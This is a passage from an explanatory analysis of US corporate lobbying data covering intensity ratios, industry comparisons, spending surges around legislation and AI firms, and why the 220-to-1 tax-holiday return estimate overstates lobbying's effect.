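Growth has a smaller effect than these gaps suggest. When Lincoln followed the same companies over time, each extra 1,000 employees came with about $7,700 more lobbying a year, and each extra $1 billion in sales came with about $48,000 more. At that rate, a company whose sales doubled from $5 billion to $10 billion would add about $240,000. If its lobbying rose by $3 million instead, most of the increase would probably come from something particular to the company. Company-specific causes also explain almost all of the yearly variation in lobbying growth.

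These results show a problem with lobbying intensity, which is lobbying spending divided by sales. Applying one normal ratio to every company assumes that lobbying rises in proportion to sales. Companies in Lincoln's sample spent roughly $100,000 on lobbying per $1 billion in sales, but each additional $1 billion in sales was associated with only $48,000 more in lobbying. A fast-growing company's ratio will therefore tend to fall, even if the company is as interested in politics as before.

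It is also unclear why lobbying and firm size are related at all. Lincoln suggests the correlation may arise because both follow power laws. But *Measures of the Capital Network of the U.S. Economy* (2024) found that a lognormal fitted US companies' assets better than a power law in every year it tested. The same was true of wages when each legal entity was counted separately, but adding subsidiaries' wages to those of the parent company brought the distribution closer to a power law.

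### Averages and top-spender lists as baselines

Because spending is so uneven, the mean is a poor guide to what is normal. If the amounts are roughly lognormal, only about one in five companies that lobby spends more than the mean. The mean is even less useful when it includes companies that do not lobby. Across all 1,711 companies in Lincoln's study, the mean is about $450,000 a year, but three-quarters of them spent nothing in a typical year.

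Rules based on the standard deviation work badly too. Kerr and colleagues report a mean of $475,000 for companies that lobbied and a standard deviation of $892,000, so one standard deviation below the mean is a negative amount, which no company can spend. It is safer to check whether similar companies usually lobby, and then what percentage of those that do spend more than the company in question.

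Lists of top spenders mostly show which large companies have lobbied heavily for years. General Electric was in the top ten in all 18 years that Lincoln covered, so an observer would learn almost nothing from finding it there again. A company that had never lobbied and then spent $2 million in its first year would be much more unusual, but it would fall far short of the top ten, since tenth place required about $13 million a year.

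A company's absolute spending can matter even when that spending is normal for the company's size. *David and Goliath* (2019), a study of privacy lobbying in the EU, questions whether any average is a sensible measure of lobbying power. In its data, the combined lobbying budget of Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft was only slightly smaller than the combined budget of 166 NGOs. Each of the five could have looked ordinary beside the other four, so an observer would also need to know a company's share of all the lobbying on an issue, which can only be roughly estimated from US reports.

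## Spending statistics: how industries differ

One way to judge whether a company lobbies a lot is to compare it with others in its industry. American makers of drugs and health products spent more on lobbying than any other industry in all but one quarter between 2010 and mid-2025, according to The Fulcrum's *Pharma Industry and Ballard Partners Dominate the Lobbying Space* (2025). But these rankings depend on how broadly each industry is defined, and they can reverse when spending is measured as a share of sales.

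### Totals in dollars

The drug industry totals below come from OpenSecrets' *Drug companies involved in TrumpRx boosted lobbying by 23%* (2026). OpenSecrets also compiled the health, finance and energy figures. Inside Climate News (2025) gives the 2024 total for the energy sector, and SEJ's *Energy Sector Has Spent Hundreds of Millions of Dollars on Lobbying* (2025) gives the half-year total. Bloomberg Government's *US Utility Lobbying Jumps 14% Amid AI Boom, Clean Energy Turmoil* (2025) gives the utility figure, and Jonas's *Oil and gas lobbying reached $38 million in early 2025* (2025) gives the oil and gas figure. Issue One, a political reform group, compiled both technology totals and published one in early 2026 and the other in July.

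| Sector or industry | Period | US federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Health sector | 2025 | $868 million |
| Drugs and health products | 2025 | $457.3 million |
| Drugs and health products | First quarter of 2026 | over $131 million |
| Finance, insurance and real estate sector | 2025 | $711 million |
| Securities and investment | 2025 | $195 million |
| Energy and natural resources sector | 2024 | $435 million |
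| Energy and natural resources sector | First half of 2025 | nearly $240 million |
| Oil and gas | 2024 | over $153 million |
| Electric utilities | 2024 | $132 million |
| Eight large technology companies | 2025 | $71 million |
| Eleven large technology companies and their main associations | First half of 2026 | $41.8 million |

Finance outspends the drug industry on lobbying only when investment firms, insurers and property companies are counted together as one sector. The securities and investment industry alone spent less than half as much as drug makers.

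The electronics industry was the second-biggest spender in the second quarter of 2025. Drug makers spent $105.4 million, 38% more, which puts electronics at about $76 million. The eight technology companies in the table include chipmakers and social media firms, so their total is not a total for the electronics or internet industry. Meta accounted for 37% of the eight companies' spending.

Defense companies spend less on lobbying than people might expect. In the first half of 2025 the defense sector ranked below energy and natural resources, according to Inside Climate News, so it spent less than $240 million. Defense is still a common subject in lobbying reports. Bloomberg Government's *Top Lobbying Firms* (2026) counts 11,107 filings that listed it in 2025, up 14% in a year, compared with 7,274 for energy and nuclear power. Any organization can list defense as a subject, so these counts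 are a poor measure of an industry's spending.

An industry can also lead in total spending simply because many of its members lobby. The 17 drug companies in TrumpRx, the White House's drug-pricing program, spent nearly $134 million on lobbying in 2025, according to OpenSecrets. They averaged $7.9 million each, slightly less than the $8.9 million average for the eight technology companies Issue One examined. The 17 include most of the drug industry's biggest spenders but account for only 29% of the industry's total.

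### Spending compared with sales

Lobbying intensity, which is lobbying spending relative to sales, is a fairer way to compare industries of different sizes. The spending and sales figures should cover the same companies, but industry lobbying totals usually include trade associations, which have no comparable sales. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) gives both figures for the leading lobbyists in the American energy sector.

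Kang sorted the biggest spenders of 2007 and 2008 into four groups by their main source of energy. To be included, a company or association had to account for at least 2.5% of its group's lobbying, or 1.5% in renewables. The 42 that qualified did about two-thirds of the sector's lobbying. The coal, nuclear and renewable groups include electric utilities that mainly use those sources. The last two columns below are calculated from Kang's totals.

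| Group | Lobbying, 2007–2008 | Sales, 2007 | Lobbying as a share of sales | Lobbying as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | $160.6 million | $1,444 billion | 0.011% | 0.014% |
| Nuclear | $70.7 million | $88 billion | 0.08% | 0.036% |
| Coal | $139.6 million | $72 billion | 0.19% | 0.055% |
| Renewables | $30.4 million | $15 billion | 0.21% | 0.074% |

Oil and gas companies spent the most in dollars but by far the least relative to their sales. As a share of sales, the renewable group spent almost twenty times as much as oil and gas. The table divides two years of lobbying spending by one year of sales, so yearly percentages would be about half as large, but the ratios between the groups would be about the same.

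The percentages are also too high because the lobbying column includes trade associations, which spend money from many members, while the sales column covers only the leading US-listed companies. This probably affects renewables most, since six of the group's twelve members are associations. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because even with half of its lobbying removed, the renewable group's intensity would be about nine times that of oil and gas.

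The choice of size measure makes a bigger difference. Relative to assets, the renewable group spent only about five times as much on lobbying as the oil and gas group. Oil companies had unusually high sales for their assets, so dividing by sales makes their lobbying look especially small.

A rough check on one company suggests that a large spender in the drug industry, which now spends the most on lobbying, can still have a low intensity. Bristol Myers Squibb spent a little over $10 million on lobbying in 2025, according to OpenSecrets. That is about 0.08% of the $13.3 billion that one drug, the anti-clotting medicine Eliquis, brought in during 2024. The company also sells other drugs, so its intensity was lower than that. The coal group's yearly figure was about 0.1%.

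Similar ratios for European industries would only be minimums, because of the cost bands in the EU register.

### Exposure to regulation

Companies have more to gain from lobbying when government decisions strongly affect their profits. This is probably a large part of why drug makers spend so much. Since 2022, a US law has allowed Medicare, the federal health program for older Americans, to negotiate some drug prices. Of the 17 companies in the TrumpRx group, the two whose lobbying grew fastest in 2025 both sold drugs with deep price cuts in 2026. Bristol Myers Squibb, which sells Eliquis, faced a 56% cut for that drug and raised its lobbying by 84%. AstraZeneca faced a 68% cut for its diabetes drug Farxiga and raised its lobbying by 55%.

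The timing fits, but the administration was also preparing a 100% tariff on imported patented drugs and offering exemptions to companies that agreed to its pricing terms. The spending figures don't show how much of the lobbying was about prices and how much was about the tariff.

Kang's data cover 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008, such as tax credits for solar power and limits on mercury from power plants. Groups directly affected by more of these policies also lobbied on more of them.

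| Group | Policies that directly affected it | Policies it lobbied on |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 50% | 67% |
| Renewables | 47% | 62% |
| Coal | 27% | 50% |
| Nuclear | 20% | 49% |

The figures in the second column are probably too high, because Kang assumed that a company that listed a bill had lobbied on every energy policy in it. The ranking still supports the idea that exposure draws companies into lobbying, but it does not explain how much they spend. The coal group lobbied on fewer policies than the renewable group but spent more than four times as much. A few very costly proposals may matter more to a company than dozens of minor ones, so an observer would need to know what each policy was worth to the company, not just how many there were.

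A heavily regulated industry may also spend less when officials already agree with it. Oil and gas companies spent $38 million in the first quarter of 2025, compared with $44 million a year earlier, as a friendlier administration took office. Critics cited by SEJ argue that the industry can spend less because the administration readily grants its requests. Renewable energy companies, which were losing federal support, raised their spending from $16.2 million in the second quarter of 2024 to $21.7 million a year later. Low lobbying intensity is therefore weak evidence that an industry has little influence.

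### Government as a customer

The start-up Coretsu's spending on lobbying resembles a sales budget because the government is its customer, and the same may be true of whole industries. The federal budget was by far the most common subject of lobbying in 2025, with 22,422 filings by Bloomberg Government's count, compared with 14,085 on taxes. Public money attracts lobbyists, but many of them work for clients that are not contractors, such as universities, which have long hired lobbyists to seek federal funds.

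Defense would be the natural test of this explanation, since its main customer is the government. The test would have to compare the sector's lobbying with its sales, because a smaller industry can spend less in total and still have a higher intensity. Defense's total is smaller than energy's, but that alone is weak evidence against the explanation.

Drug company lobbying shows why government's roles as customer and regulator are hard to separate. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, which make the best-known weight-loss drugs, both lobbied for a bill that would let Medicare pay for them. In 2025 Lilly raised its total lobbying spending by nearly 33%, to $11.2 million, and Novo Nordisk raised its by more than 37%, to $7.23 million. In November the White House announced a deal that both cut the drugs' prices and opened a very large market for them by allowing Medicare and Medicaid to cover them.

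### Large firms that can share the cost

The third explanation is that when a company lobbies for a rule that helps its whole industry, its competitors benefit without spending anything. Suppose a rule change would be worth $100 million to an industry and a campaign for it would cost $5 million. With four equal companies, each would gain $25 million, so any of them would be willing to pay for the whole campaign. With 100 equal companies, each would gain $1 million, and none would pay for it alone. Industries with a few large firms should therefore lobby more.

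Lincoln cites a study of 8,186 public companies in which only 8% lobbied on foreign policy, and these tended to be the largest companies in concentrated industries. But large companies are more likely to lobby in any case, so this does not show how much concentration itself matters.

Companies share lobbying costs through trade associations. PhRMA, the main association of drug makers, spent $38.2 million in 2025, more than three times as much as Lilly. Another drug association, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, lost Pfizer, AbbVie and GSK in recent years. Its lobbying spending fell by nearly 58% in four years, to $5.6 million. Such a drop would be expected if shared lobbying depends on a few large members, but the companies may have left for reasons that also made the association less active.

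The theory works less well for lobbying that benefits one company. Lincoln describes research by political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Beth Leech, who found that corporations were most dominant on issues where few groups lobbied. A company lobbying alone on an issue has nobody to share the cost with, and often no competitors who would benefit for free.

An industry with a few very large firms can also have low lobbying intensity. The seven leading oil and gas companies in Kang's data had average sales of about $206 billion, compared with $2.4 billion for the six renewable companies. As a group, the oil and gas companies had 98 times the sales but did only about five times the lobbying. A meeting or a legal analysis costs a large company much the same as a small one, so big firms can lobby heavily and still spend a tiny share of their sales.

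### How narrowly to define an industry

The energy sector is too broad to serve as a peer group for lobbying intensity. Kang's 42 leading companies and associations together spent 0.025% of sales on lobbying, but the coal group spent nearly eight times that share of its sales, and the oil and gas group spent less than half of it.

Spending is uneven even within a single industry. Among all 559 energy companies and associations that filed lobbying reports in 2007 and 2008, the median spent $160,000 over the two years and the mean was about $1,087,000. The mean was nearly seven times the median, compared with roughly five times among the companies from all industries that Lincoln studied. The top tenth, 55 companies and associations, did 76% of the spending. They averaged about $8.4 million each, compared with less than $300,000 for the rest. Spending among banks is only a little more even.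 In a study of 239 banks that Lincoln cites, the mean was about $1.5 million and the median about $400,000.

A company's industry is also a poor predictor of how its spending will change, because industry-wide changes in a given year account for only 2% of the growth in lobbying that Lincoln measured. Industry comparisons are therefore more useful for judging a company's usual level of lobbying than for judging a sudden increase.

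A sensible peer group for comparing spending levels would contain companies that face the same main laws and sell to the same kinds of customers, such as coal-burning utilities rather than all energy companies. Groups this narrow tend to be small. Kang's four groups have between 8 and 12 members each. In a group of eight, an ordinary company has a one-in-eight chance of being the top spender. Showing that a company outspends 99% of its peers requires at least 100 peers. The leading AI developers are an even smaller group. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but it has only a few close competitors for comparison.

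If a group is too small, an observer can add companies of similar size from related industries. This makes the percentages more reliable but brings back some of the differences in regulation and customers that the narrow group avoided.

Very similar companies may also act together. Fifteen of the 17 TrumpRx drug companies increased their lobbying in 2025, eight of them by at least 25%. Of the 526 lobbyists who worked for the companies, 166 represented more than one company, and one lobbyist represented 13. Lilly's 33% increase would look fairly ordinary within this group, but it was more than twice the 15% rise in spending across the whole drug industry.

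## How lobbying rises and falls around legislation

Companies usually lobby more when the government is about to make a decision that affects them. To judge a jump in a company's lobbying, an observer therefore needs to know what an ordinary surge looks like, including how long it lasts and which companies take part. American records show that a company can join a surge on one issue without much change in its total lobbying spending.

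### The H-1B visa cap

The 2004 fall in the cap on H-1B visas shows how companies respond to a deadline. The cap was originally 65,000 a year. Congress raised it temporarily in 1998 and 2000, partly because companies lobbied for more visas. Then the technology industry slumped. The 2001 visas lasted the whole year and some went unused in 2002 and 2003, so companies had little reason to lobby about the cap. In 2004 the increases expired and visas became scarce again.

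Kerr and colleagues measured how much each of their 171 companies needed the visas in two ways. They counted its visa applications, and they used inventors' names to estimate what share of its patents came from people of Chinese or Indian origin. That share was over 30% at Intel. They chose these two groups because China and India accounted for more than half of all H-1B visas.

The share of these companies that lobbied on skilled immigration doubled, which means a rise from about 10 companies to about 20. Half of those lobbying on the visas in 2004 had lobbied before, but not on this issue. The companies that needed the visas most were the most likely to start lobbying on them. For each extra 10% of dependence, the chance that a company lobbied on the issue rose by a further 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points after the cut. This small effect adds up because companies differed enormously in how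 many visas they sought. At that rate, a company ten times as dependent on the visas as another would have seen its chance rise by 7 to 10 points more.

Among companies that lobbied every year, the amount a company already spent on lobbying made no measurable difference to how strongly it responded. Some companies with little need for the visas joined in, while others that needed them at least thirty times as much but had never lobbied stayed out.

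Congress quickly offered some relief in a spending bill, signed in December 2004, that exempted up to 20,000 people with a master's or higher degree from the cap. Even so, every company that had lobbied on the visas in 2001–2003 did so again in 2004–2006, and eight companies lobbied on them in all three of the later years.

Someone looking only at total spending could easily have missed this. More than 70 of the 171 companies lobbied on at least ten subjects in a single year, so adding one more might not have cost much. A company's total could also have risen for an unrelated reason, such as the temporary tax break on foreign profits that Congress passed the same year.

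### Lobbying after a law passes

Lobbying often continues after Congress passes a bill. In *Three Essays on Lobbying* (2014), the political scientist Hye Young You analyzed more than 630,000 lobbying reports from 1998 to 2012 and found that almost half of the lobbying on specific bills took place after Congress had passed them. The exact split is uncertain because, for most of those years, each report covered six months and could include work from both before and after a vote.

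Companies keep lobbying after a law passes because many laws set general aims and leave agencies to write the detailed rules. A company can then ask for a definition or exemption that mainly benefits itself. In You's model, large companies and trade associations bear most of the cost of lobbying before the vote, and others join later to claim a share of the benefits. The reports also show that lobbyists were more likely to approach agencies after a law passed, and that companies relied more on their own staff than on outside firms. A company that first lobbies on a law six months after it passes may therefore be behaving normally.

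The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which rewrote American financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, attracted far more lobbying than the visas did. Ban and You (2019), in *Presence and influence in lobbying*, studied both its passage through Congress and the later rulemaking, and counted more than 2,900 organizations that lobbied on it. As with the visas, the increase came from companies with a lot at stake. Banks that earned more from trading and securitization (packaging loans and selling them to investors) significantly increased their lobbying once the bill appeared, according to Gibson Brandon and Odabasioglu (2021).

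Total lobbying spending by the public companies in Lincoln's study peaked in 2010, the year Dodd-Frank and the Affordable Care Act became law, and then leveled off. This suggests companies kept much of the lobbying capacity they had built up. But spending had been growing since 1998, and a total for all industries cannot show how much those two laws added.

### The surge in 2025

Bloomberg Government found that the number of lobbying reports listing trade rose 42% in 2025. Reports listing taxation rose 20%, and those listing manufacturing rose 18%.

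The increase in tax lobbying was predictable. Much of the 2017 tax law was due to expire at the end of 2025, so companies had known for years that Congress would have to decide what to keep. Congress did so in a large tax-and-spending bill that summer. Trade lobbying increased the most, but following bills in Congress would not have explained why, because President Trump imposed new tariffs through executive action. The Office of the US Trade Representative, the vice president's office and the National Economic Council had the biggest increases in lobbying reports that named them.

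Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026) shows that companies also changed whom they hired. Revenue rose 15% at Akin, a firm with a large trade practice, and more than 20% at K&L Gates. At Ballard Partners, which has ties to the Trump administration, revenue rose more than 350%, from less than $20 million to over $88 million. Checkmate Government Relations, run by a friend of Donald Trump Jr., earned about $21.4 million in its first year with a Washington office. Many companies hired well-connected new lobbying firms in 2025, so a company that did so was not unusual.

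The counts of reports do not show how many companies were new to lobbying. Companies rarely start lobbying, so most of the increase probably came from existing clients that added trade or taxes to the issues they lobbied on, as happened with the visas.

### AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Lobbying on AI grew at the same time. Lobbying firms earned a record $37.2 million from AI-related work in the fourth quarter of 2025, up 38% from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The leading AI developers' own spending grew faster. OpenAI's rose nearly 70% in 2025, to almost $3 million, and Anthropic's rose more than 330%, to $3.1 million.

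Both companies set records in each of the first two quarters of 2026. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million. POGO calculates that this was 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter.

The AI companies had plenty to lobby about. At least 99 AI bills have been introduced in the current Congress, and about half are meant to reduce harms from the technology, according to a classification by the American Action Forum, a policy research group, that POGO cites. But the number of bills does not explain why spending rose in a particular quarter, because bills can sit in committee for months and most never become law. Meta, also a major AI developer, faced the same Congress, yet its third-quarter spending rose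 only about 2% from a year earlier, when it was $5.8 million according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

OpenAI and Anthropic had other reasons to spend more. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) notes that both were preparing to go public and had told Congress they were lobbying on copyright and defense procurement, among other subjects. They were also fairly new to lobbying, and newcomers' spending tends to rise for a while before it levels off. With only a few years of records, an observer cannot tell how much of their spending growth was a response to proposed laws and how much came from building a Washington office.

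Spending at the larger technology companies was steadier but still varied from quarter to quarter. The figures below come from Axios for 2025 and The Next Web for 2026, with the first quarter of 2026 calculated from the reported changes.

| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | about $7.0 million | $6.0 million |
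| Amazon | $4.4 million | about $4.4 million | $4.4 million |
| Google | $3.6 million | about $2.9 million | $3.6 million |
| Microsoft | $2.0 million | about $2.4 million | $2.7 million |

Google's lobbying spending rose 25% between the first and second quarters of 2026, returning to its level of the previous summer. Someone who saw only those two quarters might take the rise for the start of a campaign. Comparing a quarter with several earlier ones, including the same quarter a year before, would avoid this mistake.

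Inconsistent counts can also create a false spike. POGO's growth rates imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, but The Next Web and Issue One both give figures that add up to only $4.42 million. POGO may have added outside lobbying firms' reports to the companies' own, which would count some money twice. An observer who took the second quarter from The Next Web and the third from POGO would see a 70% jump in three months, instead of the 23% in POGO's own figures. Issue One also gives $5.3 million for Google's parent company, Alphabet, in the second quarter, nearly 50% more than The Next Web's figure for Google, perhaps because it includes other subsidiaries.

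### The presidential cycle

Lobbying also follows the four-year presidential term. Conway and colleagues averaged the quarterly lobbying of S&P 500 companies over the four terms from 2009 to 2024. Spending rose during the first year after an inauguration, stayed level until the midterm elections, and then slowly declined until the next presidential election. Campaign donations instead climbed before the midterms, fell back afterward, and peaked just before the presidential election. Conway and colleagues conclude that companies lobby most when policymaking is most active and cut back as an administration nears its end.

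Older data partly support this. Kerr and colleagues report that in 1998–2006, companies tended to start lobbying in the year before a federal election, which is the first year of a new Congress.

Four terms are a small sample, and in three of them Congress passed major laws in the first two years: the health and financial reforms of 2010, the tax law of 2017, and the infrastructure and climate laws of 2021 and 2022. The average may mostly reflect those laws. Conway and colleagues also put lobbying and donations on a common scale to compare them, so their results show the shape of the cycle but not how many dollars a typical company adds.

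Some increase was to be expected in 2025 even without the tariffs, because it was the first year of a presidential term. The AI companies' increase in the third quarter of 2026 fits the cycle less well, because lobbying is usually level just before the midterms. Law360's *Firms See Mixed Q3 Lobbying Results Ahead Of Midterms* reports record revenue at some lobbying firms that quarter and declines at others.

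### How much of a company's growth its industry shares

Companies in the same industry can change their lobbying spending in opposite directions even when the industry's total barely changes. The eight largest American defense contractors cut their combined lobbying spending by 3.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web. L3Harris's spending fell by almost 45%, while Boeing's rose by 13%.

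Lincoln measured how common such differences are, using companies that lobbied in two consecutive years. The calculation splits each company's yearly growth in lobbying into parts:

growth = constant + industry effect for that year + remainder

The industry effect is what companies in the same industry have in common that year, including any change that affects the whole economy, such as an election. The remainder is specific to the company. Lincoln found that the variance of this remainder was 98% of the variance of growth, so industry and year together accounted for only 2%.

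Industry-wide surges can still be sizable. A split of 98% to 2% means that the company-specific part of growth has a standard deviation seven times as large as the shared part. Suppose the two standard deviations are 70 and 10 percentage points. A 10-point rise across the industry would be nearly invisible in any one company's record, but averaging 100 companies would shrink the company-specific variation to about 7 points and make the rise easier to see.

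The 98% figure is also probably too high for industries as most people understand them, because Lincoln used only five very broad groups. One combines information companies with finance, so a telephone company and a Wall Street bank count as the same industry. Another, manufacturing, includes both drug makers and aircraft makers. If every bank had doubled its lobbying over Dodd-Frank while telephone companies did nothing, the calculation would have counted much of that shared response as company-specific. With 85 combinations of group and year and roughly 6,000 growth rates, chance could account for more than half of the 2% that the groups explain.

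Small spenders make the growth rates noisy. For much of the period, companies reported their spending every six months, rounded to the nearest $20,000. A company whose spending rose from $29,000 to $31,000 would have reported $20,000 and then $40,000, so a 7% increase would appear as a 100% increase. The calculation gives that company as much weight as it gives General Electric. It also leaves out companies in the year they start lobbying, because they have no previous spending to compare against.

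Companies in narrower industries can change their lobbying together, as when 15 of the 17 drug companies in the TrumpRx program raised theirs in 2025. Given Lincoln's result, though, an observer should not expect every company to follow its industry. A 40% rise at one company while its competitors stay level is weak evidence of anything unusual, especially if the company spends little.

### Checking a spike against the calendar

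Before calling a spike unusual, an observer should find out which government decisions affecting the company were pending. A law's expiry date is especially useful because it is public years ahead, and the company cannot have brought it about by lobbying that year. A newly introduced bill is weaker evidence because the company may have lobbied for its introduction, and that lobbying may be part of the spike.

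The calendar should continue after a law passes until agencies finish writing the rules, and it should include executive actions such as the 2025 tariffs. For a company in Delaware's proposed program for AI-run businesses, many of the important dates would be for state actions, such as a decision on which state laws the company could ignore.

The observer can then check whether other companies affected by the same decision also lobbied on it. The subjects and bill numbers in their lobbying reports may show this even when their total spending hardly changes. If those companies lobbied on the decision and had lobbied before, similar lobbying by the company in question would be ordinary.

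A deadline can explain why a company lobbied when it did, but first-time lobbyists are still unusual. Even when the visa cap fell by two-thirds, almost no companies started lobbying because of it. An AI-run company would probably be young and have no lobbying record, so its first report could stand out even if the reason for it was obvious.

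## Tax savings compared with lobbying costs

The best-known estimate of what companies gain from lobbying is $220 for every dollar they spend. Three University of Kansas professors calculated it from a one-time tax break in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004. The estimate compares total tax savings with total lobbying spending, so it does not show how much of the savings the lobbying caused. A later study of the same law produced much lower figures.

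### The 2004 tax holiday

In 2004 the United States taxed American companies on profits they earned anywhere in the world. A company could usually delay the tax on foreign profits until it brought the money home, or "repatriated" it, and it then got credit for the foreign tax it had paid. For example, a company that earned $100 abroad and paid $20 in tax there would owe another $15 when it brought the money home, because the US rate was 35% (Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes 2009, *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say*). Many companies preferred to leave the money abroad.

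The 2004 law let companies take a one-time deduction of 85% of the foreign profits they repatriated. They paid 35% tax on the remaining 15%, an effective rate of 5.25%. According to a University of Kansas press release, *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009), 843 companies brought home more than $312 billion at the reduced rate.

Researchers can rarely measure what a tax change is worth to a company, because tax returns are confidential. This time, companies disclosed the amounts in their audited accounts. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, used these accounts to study 476 companies that repatriated $298 billion between them. They identified 93 companies that had lobbied for the tax break. As Alexander and colleagues report, those 93 repatriated $208 billion, saved an estimated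 $62.5 billion in tax and spent $282.7 million on lobbying:

$62.5 billion ÷ $282.7 million ≈ 221

The drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, a ratio of at least 235 to 1.

Stephen Mazza, one of the three professors, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Why do firms lobby?*, 2009) that the estimate was conservative because the cost included everything the companies spent on tax lobbying in those years. He also said that nobody knew whether such a ratio was normal.

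The estimated savings, however, look too high. They equal about 30% of the money repatriated, roughly the full difference between the 35% and 5.25% rates, as if the companies had paid no foreign tax. Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, found a median foreign tax rate of 25.6% among politically active multinationals. A company paying that rate would have owed another 9.4% in US tax, and the holiday would have saved it about 8% of the money it repatriated. If all 93 companies had paid that rate, they would have saved about $16.6 billion, or $59 per dollar of lobbying. The true figure is probably between $59 and $220, since much of the money came from tax havens, where companies pay little foreign tax.

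Both figures also assume that the companies would otherwise have brought the money home and paid the full tax. Dharmapala and colleagues report that American multinationals brought home about $300 billion in 2005, compared with an average of around $60 billion a year over the previous five years. Without the holiday, most of that money would probably have stayed abroad for the time being, untaxed by the United States.

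### Why 220 to 1 is not a return

The figure of 220 to 1 is a benefit ratio, which is companies' total tax savings divided by what they spent on lobbying. It would be a return only if the lobbying had caused all of the savings.

A company did not have to lobby to get the tax break. According to Redmiles's *Summary of Repatriated Dividend Study*, the law required the money to come from a foreign company under American control, exceed the usual amount repatriated and pay for permitted investments in the United States. The other 383 companies that Alexander and colleagues studied repatriated about $90 billion and saved up to $27 billion, apparently without lobbying for the provision. Pfizer repatriated $37 billion, more than any other company, and saved up to about $11 billion in tax. It would have saved the same amount if the law had passed without its help.

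For the same reason, a huge ratio of tax savings to lobbying costs would be poor evidence that an AI-run company was unusually good at lobbying. A company with $1 billion abroad in 2004 could have spent $100,000 on a lobbyist who achieved nothing and still saved up to $297.5 million, a ratio of nearly 3,000 to 1.

Lobbying probably helped get the tax holiday into the law. Chen and colleagues describe a coalition of more than 50 companies that campaigned for it, with support from another group of over 30. But the companies were also lucky. The World Trade Organization had ruled an American export subsidy illegal, and in March 2004 the European Union began imposing tariffs that would rise every month until Congress repealed the subsidy. Large budget deficits had made a corporate tax cut unlikely, but repeal would bring the Treasury about $50 billion, and companies competed to influence how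 Congress used the money.

The ratio also comes from a campaign that succeeded, and a fair estimate of the return on lobbying would have to include those that failed. Companies lobbied for another holiday in the 2009 stimulus package and failed. Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and others tried again in 2011. Their coalition spent $380,000 on two lobbying firms in the first nine months of that year, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2011), a nonprofit news organization. By the time the coalition gave up in March 2012, Chen and colleagues report, it had spent $760,000 and won nothing. A few months earlier, a report by advocacy groups, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Advocacy Groups Criticize Lobbying for Repatriation Tax Holiday* (2011), had cited the 22,000% return as a reason to think such spending "could be money well spent".

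### Selection bias

The 93 companies that lobbied repatriated an average of $2.2 billion each, and the other 383 averaged about $235 million. Companies with billions of dollars abroad had much more to gain from the tax holiday, and therefore more reason to lobby for it, so the gap doesn't show that lobbying made the difference.

Companies that lobby already differ from those that do not, which causes selection bias. Researchers can reduce it by comparing companies that are otherwise similar. Alexander and colleagues controlled for industry, size, profitability, liquidity and growth prospects, and still found that companies that lobbied repatriated more. Their list of controls does not include how much profit each company had built up abroad, which would have affected both its lobbying and its repatriation.

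### Average and marginal return

Even if lobbying causes a gain, the average return can be much higher than the return on one more dollar. Suppose a company will save $1 billion if a bill passes. Its first $1 million of lobbying raises the bill's chance of passing by one percentage point, which is worth an expected $10 million. Its second $1 million raises the chance by only a tenth of a point, which is worth an expected $1 million.

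The company has spent $2 million for an expected gain of $11 million, so its average return is $5.50 per dollar. Its marginal return, the gain from the last dollar, is only $1, so it has no reason to spend more. If the bill passes, its benefit ratio will be 500 to 1.

An observer needs the marginal return to judge whether a company is spending a sensible amount on lobbying. The average return is more useful for judging how much the company has gained from lobbying overall.

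### How an instrument works

Economists often deal with selection bias by using an instrument. This is something that changes how much a company lobbies but affects the outcome in no other way. A lottery that gave some companies free lobbyists would be ideal. If the winners did $1 million more lobbying than the losers and saved $3 million more in tax, each dollar of lobbying would have saved $3. Luck alone would separate the two groups, so the winners would not tend to be the companies with the most money abroad. In general,

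effect of lobbying = (effect of the instrument on the outcome) ÷ (effect of the instrument on lobbying)

Companies were not randomly assigned to repatriate money during the tax holiday, so Dharmapala and colleagues used instruments to estimate what companies did with the money. The instruments were whether a company had faced high taxes on repatriation or kept profits in tax havens before the law, since such companies had the most to gain from the holiday. Companies spent about 79 cents of each extra dollar they brought home on buying back their own shares and 15 cents on dividends. They did not increase domestic investment or employment, even if they had promised to do so when lobbying for the holiday.

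### A lower estimate from the same law

Chen and colleagues used an instrumental variable to estimate the return on lobbying itself. They studied 511 companies that had foreign operations, a political action committee and several years of history before the law. Their instrument was the ideology of the member of Congress to whom each company gave the most in 2001–2002, scored from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). They reasoned that a company with a conservative ally would need to lobby less for a tax cut, because the ally would already favor one.

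The method has two stages:

lobbying = a + b × (ally's ideology) + controls

repatriation = c + d × (predicted lobbying) + controls

The first equation predicts each company's lobbying from its financial measures, such as cash flow and tax rates, and its ally's ideology. The second tests whether companies with higher predicted lobbying brought home more money relative to their assets. Using predicted rather than actual lobbying is meant to exclude the part that reflects a company's unmeasured reasons for wanting the tax holiday.

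For a median-sized company, with about $5.1 billion in assets, a $1 million increase in lobbying spending over 2001–2002 was associated with about $404 million more in repatriated earnings. At the median foreign tax rate, this saved $32.35 million in tax. Chen and colleagues also repeated the analysis using total lobbying spending in 2003–2004 instead of the increase, both with and without the instrumental variable.

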